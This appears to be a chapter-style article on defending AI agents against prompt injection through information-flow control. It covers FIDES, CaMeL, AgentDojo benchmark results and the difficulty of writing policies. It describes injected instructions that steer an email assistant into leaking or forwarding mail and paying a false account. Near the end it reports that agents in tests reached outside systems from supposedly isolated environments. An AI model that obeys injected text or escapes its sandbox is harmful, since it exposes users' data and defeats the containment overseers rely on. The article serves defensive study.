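| Step | Is the context trusted? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a summary | Yes | Anyone |
| The harness adds the stranger's message | No | The manager and the stranger |
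| The model searches for the reset message, and the harness adds it | No | The manager |
| The model asks the tool runner to forward the reset message to the stranger | No | The manager |

The rules allow the search because it changes nothing and sends nothing out. In the third row, the list of readers no longer includes the stranger because he was never a recipient of the reset message. The policy engine blocks the last request under both rules. The model followed the stranger's instructions throughout, but his text couldn't alter the labels or rules.

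With only the reader rule, the reset message would be protected, but the stranger could still make the assistant send him an insulting reply in the manager's name. The trust rule alone would not prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers a user's unread mail. One colleague has sent a preview of sales figures, and another, who isn't allowed to see those figures, has sent a question. Only the reader rule stops the agent from including the figures in its reply to the second colleague.

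Labels also help with flows inside a trust boundary. When the assistant saved the stranger's false bank account number on Monday, the harness could have stored the "untrusted" label with the note. The trust rule would then have blocked the payment on Friday, even though the number came from the shop's own memory store.

### FIDES and CaMeL

These rules would make an ordinary assistant almost useless after it read a single message from a stranger, because the whole context would then be untrusted. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the text and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "message 1". The model can have message 1 sent somewhere without reading it, so its context stays trusted.

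If a task requires reading the text, FIDES passes it to a separate, quarantined model that can't call tools. Suppose the manager wants her mail summarized and the summary sent to the shop's bookkeeper. The planning model requests the summary, FIDES stores it as "summary 1", and the planning model has the tool runner send "summary 1" to the bookkeeper. The stranger's message might make the summary empty or false, but it can't change the recipient or add another action.

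The developers have to relax both rules to allow this. The trust rule has to accept untrusted text in the message body, as long as the request and the recipient's address are trusted. The reader rule would block the summary because the bookkeeper couldn't read the original messages, so the developers have to let the manager's own request override it. One of Microsoft's sample rules allows such an override in a trusted context.

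Sometimes the planning model's next action depends on what a message says. For example, it should create a calendar event only if somebody asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and developers can write a rule that accepts this small amount of untrusted information. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but couldn't pass a new instruction to the planning model through a one-bit answer.

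CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also appeared in 2025. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, explains that CaMeL separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (what passes between the steps). One model turns the user's request into a short program, while a quarantined model handles outside text. For the manager's summary, the program would fetch her unread mail, have the quarantined model summarize it and show her the result. The program has no step for forwarding mail, and nothing in the mail can add one.

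FIDES chooses each step after the previous one, as an ordinary agent does. It can also reveal hidden text to the planning model if it accepts an untrusted context. CaMeL's program has to allow for different outcomes in advance, which is harder for long tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for a standard set of agent tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while an adapted version's plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches.

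The email assistant's diagram couldn't show which flows the model would choose. With a program written in advance, the developers could also inspect the possible flows for one request before any outside text arrives.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. In the attack tests, the data contains instructions from an attacker.

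With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no rules, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks and FIDES carried out 21. Once Costa and colleagues applied the rules, neither agent carried out any, so the rules alone were enough to stop these attacks. Hiding the data mainly let FIDES finish more of its work, as the completion rates without attacks show.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
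|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Under the rules, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the advantage was 16 points, partly because o1 was better at working with hidden data.

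Many refusals followed directly from the rules. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. A rule that stops untrusted text from causing payments has to block these payments too, even when the file is genuine.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data and counted attacks. They labeled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attackers use, so every attack arrived with the right label. A real team has to guess where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, which the researchers discounted after checking them by hand. Across their tests, they discounted cases where the agent did something the rules allow, such as posting a Slack message without a link. Their result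 therefore means that no attack broke the rules, although an attacker might still achieve something the rules permit.

Three papers from 2026, including *SecureClaw* and *Kairos*, compared CaMeL with their own defenses. In *SecureClaw*, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Kairos* reports that CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 28.3% to 0.4%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 87.0% to 40.4%.

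*MetaPermit* (2026) found that in many of the runs where CaMeL stopped the attack, it also left the user's task unfinished. Typically, CaMeL's program was valid but didn't do everything the user had asked. How often this happened depended partly on how reliably the underlying model could write such programs. The researchers had an interest in showing that their own systems were better, and SecureClaw's comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so the completion rates may understate what CaMeL can do. Still, all three comparisons found that CaMeL protected strongly against attacks but left many tasks unfinished.

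A defense can easily stop every attack if the agent doesn't have to remain useful. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a method that removes tools the agent doesn't seem to need stopped all 576 attacks in a banking test, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defense.

AgentDojo may also make defenses look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on tasks where the agent has to adapt its plan as it works. GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks with each defense that used it than it did with no defense. Most of the defenses blocked many harmless actions along with the attacks.

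### Somebody has to write the rules

Information-flow control moves the decision out of the model, but people still have to choose the labels and rules. To add an existing tool to Microsoft's experimental system, a developer describes the structure of its results, writes a function that carries labels through it, and writes or chooses a rule. An assistant with six tools would need 18 such pieces.

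Microsoft also suggests broad defaults, such as treating anything from the open internet as untrusted. These defaults save work but can be wrong. Microsoft's system for GitHub labels everything in a public repository (a project's shared store of code and discussions) as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. If an employee copied a customer's complaint into a private repository, the system would label any hostile text in it as trusted.

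Some rules need little labeling. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered its context. The rule blocks roughly the combination of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The agent completed its legitimate task in all five trials, but five trials of one task are little evidence of how well it would handle an office manager's ordinary work.

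Small mistakes can leave a rule with nothing to check. *The Same Zero* also tested a program that checked where an agent was about to send something. The program looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A developer who copied the rule to an email assistant would have had a policy engine that never checked an address.

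Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether an outside check still works after an agent has failed completely. One agent in their system approves actions and another carries them out. They replaced the approving agent with a routine that forged every approval. Every unsafe action went ahead without an outside check, but none went ahead when the software also compared each action with a separate policy.

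A digital signature on the approval didn't help if the attacker had the signing key. The signature could show whose key had approved an action, but not whether the policy allowed it.

Their main policy was a copy of the answer key for scoring the trials, so this result shows that the software enforced the policy, not that the policy was right. A separate policy, written by hand, worked equally well. But the same group wrote it, and it agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a team would do with a new system.

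Commercial products have the same limit. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose checking every operation that crosses the boundaries around an agent's prompts, tools, data or context. They report that their system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms. These are the researchers' own results, and Rajagopalan works for a security company. The researchers also leave the important work of setting the policy to the customer: "We provide the mechanism—end users supply the policy."

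### Harm that the rules allow

If the manager asks the assistant to write a fake invoice and send it to a customer, the request comes from a trusted user, so the context is trusted and the trust rule lets the assistant send the message. The reader rule also allows this, because the invoice contains nothing the customer shouldn't see. FIDES isn't meant to stop such a request, because Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy.

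The phishing email passes for the same reason. A company could write other rules, for example requiring a second employee to approve invoices above a certain amount, but it would have to know which abuses to expect.

FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak. An outsider who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, might work out something about the confidential data that influenced those choices. To prevent this completely, developers would have to forbid nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues accept the leak because an agent that restricted would be impractical.

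### Comparing a diagram with the program

Even a good rule protects only the routes that pass through the policy engine. If another part of the program can send mail directly, a stranger may be able to bypass the check. A diagram that shows only what the developers intended won't include that route.

Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, looked for differences between Microsoft software and the data-flow diagrams its developers had drawn. Their tool produces a diagram from a compiled program by examining which functions the program calls, then compares it with the developers' diagram. A partly automatic check was attractive because one large Microsoft project had more than 1,400 diagrams.

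Even the diagram of Minesweeper, a simple game, left out the registry, where Windows stores settings, and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls.

The researchers then examined part of an operating system that was still under development. In their first comparison, 11 items matched, 44 appeared only in the program, and 30 appeared only in the developers' diagram. Most of the differences were false alarms, because the researchers had grouped the program's functions without asking the developers. After an hour-long meeting and a few emails, they could explain all the differences. One was informative because it showed that a process saved settings by starting a second program, which wrote them to the registry. This wasn't a security flaw, but Abi-Antoun and colleagues thought the threat model should have included it.

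The most serious finding came from software for the Domain Name System, which translates names such as web addresses into network addresses. The software's threat model referred to program files that no longer existed. Within minutes, the tool produced a new diagram, which showed a connection that nobody expected. That connection led the researchers to a call to a function whose documentation discouraged using it for security reasons. The developers agreed to take action.

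These examples show that diagrams can omit important connections, even at a company that requires people to sign off on its diagrams. With only three examples from one company, we can't tell how often diagrams are wrong.

The tool also couldn't find trust boundaries in the program. It copied them from the developers' diagram into the new one, so if a developer had drawn a boundary that no code enforced, the comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

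The web shop's developers could use a similar tool to check whether any of their code sends mail without going through the policy engine. They need records of actual use to learn what the model tries to send. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes records that connect each source of data with the actions it influenced. David C also recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

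### Test environments that were not isolated

Test environments also have trust boundaries, which developers may rely on to keep a model away from other people's systems while testing it for dangerous skills. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had reached outside systems from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed the same year that its models had reached outside organizations' systems during tests.

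If a team believes a test environment is isolated, its diagram won't include any outside systems, and STRIDE per element will produce no questions about them. An assessment that relies on such a boundary is therefore valid only while the boundary holds. A maker that concludes a test is safe because the model has no internet access should explain what blocks the access, how it checked that the block works, and what the model could reach if the block failed. The maker can't answer these questions with a low test score, because the score measures how well the model performed the task, not how well the environment contained it.

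The maker also has to repeat the check, because somebody may change a network setting between tests, and a barrier that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.
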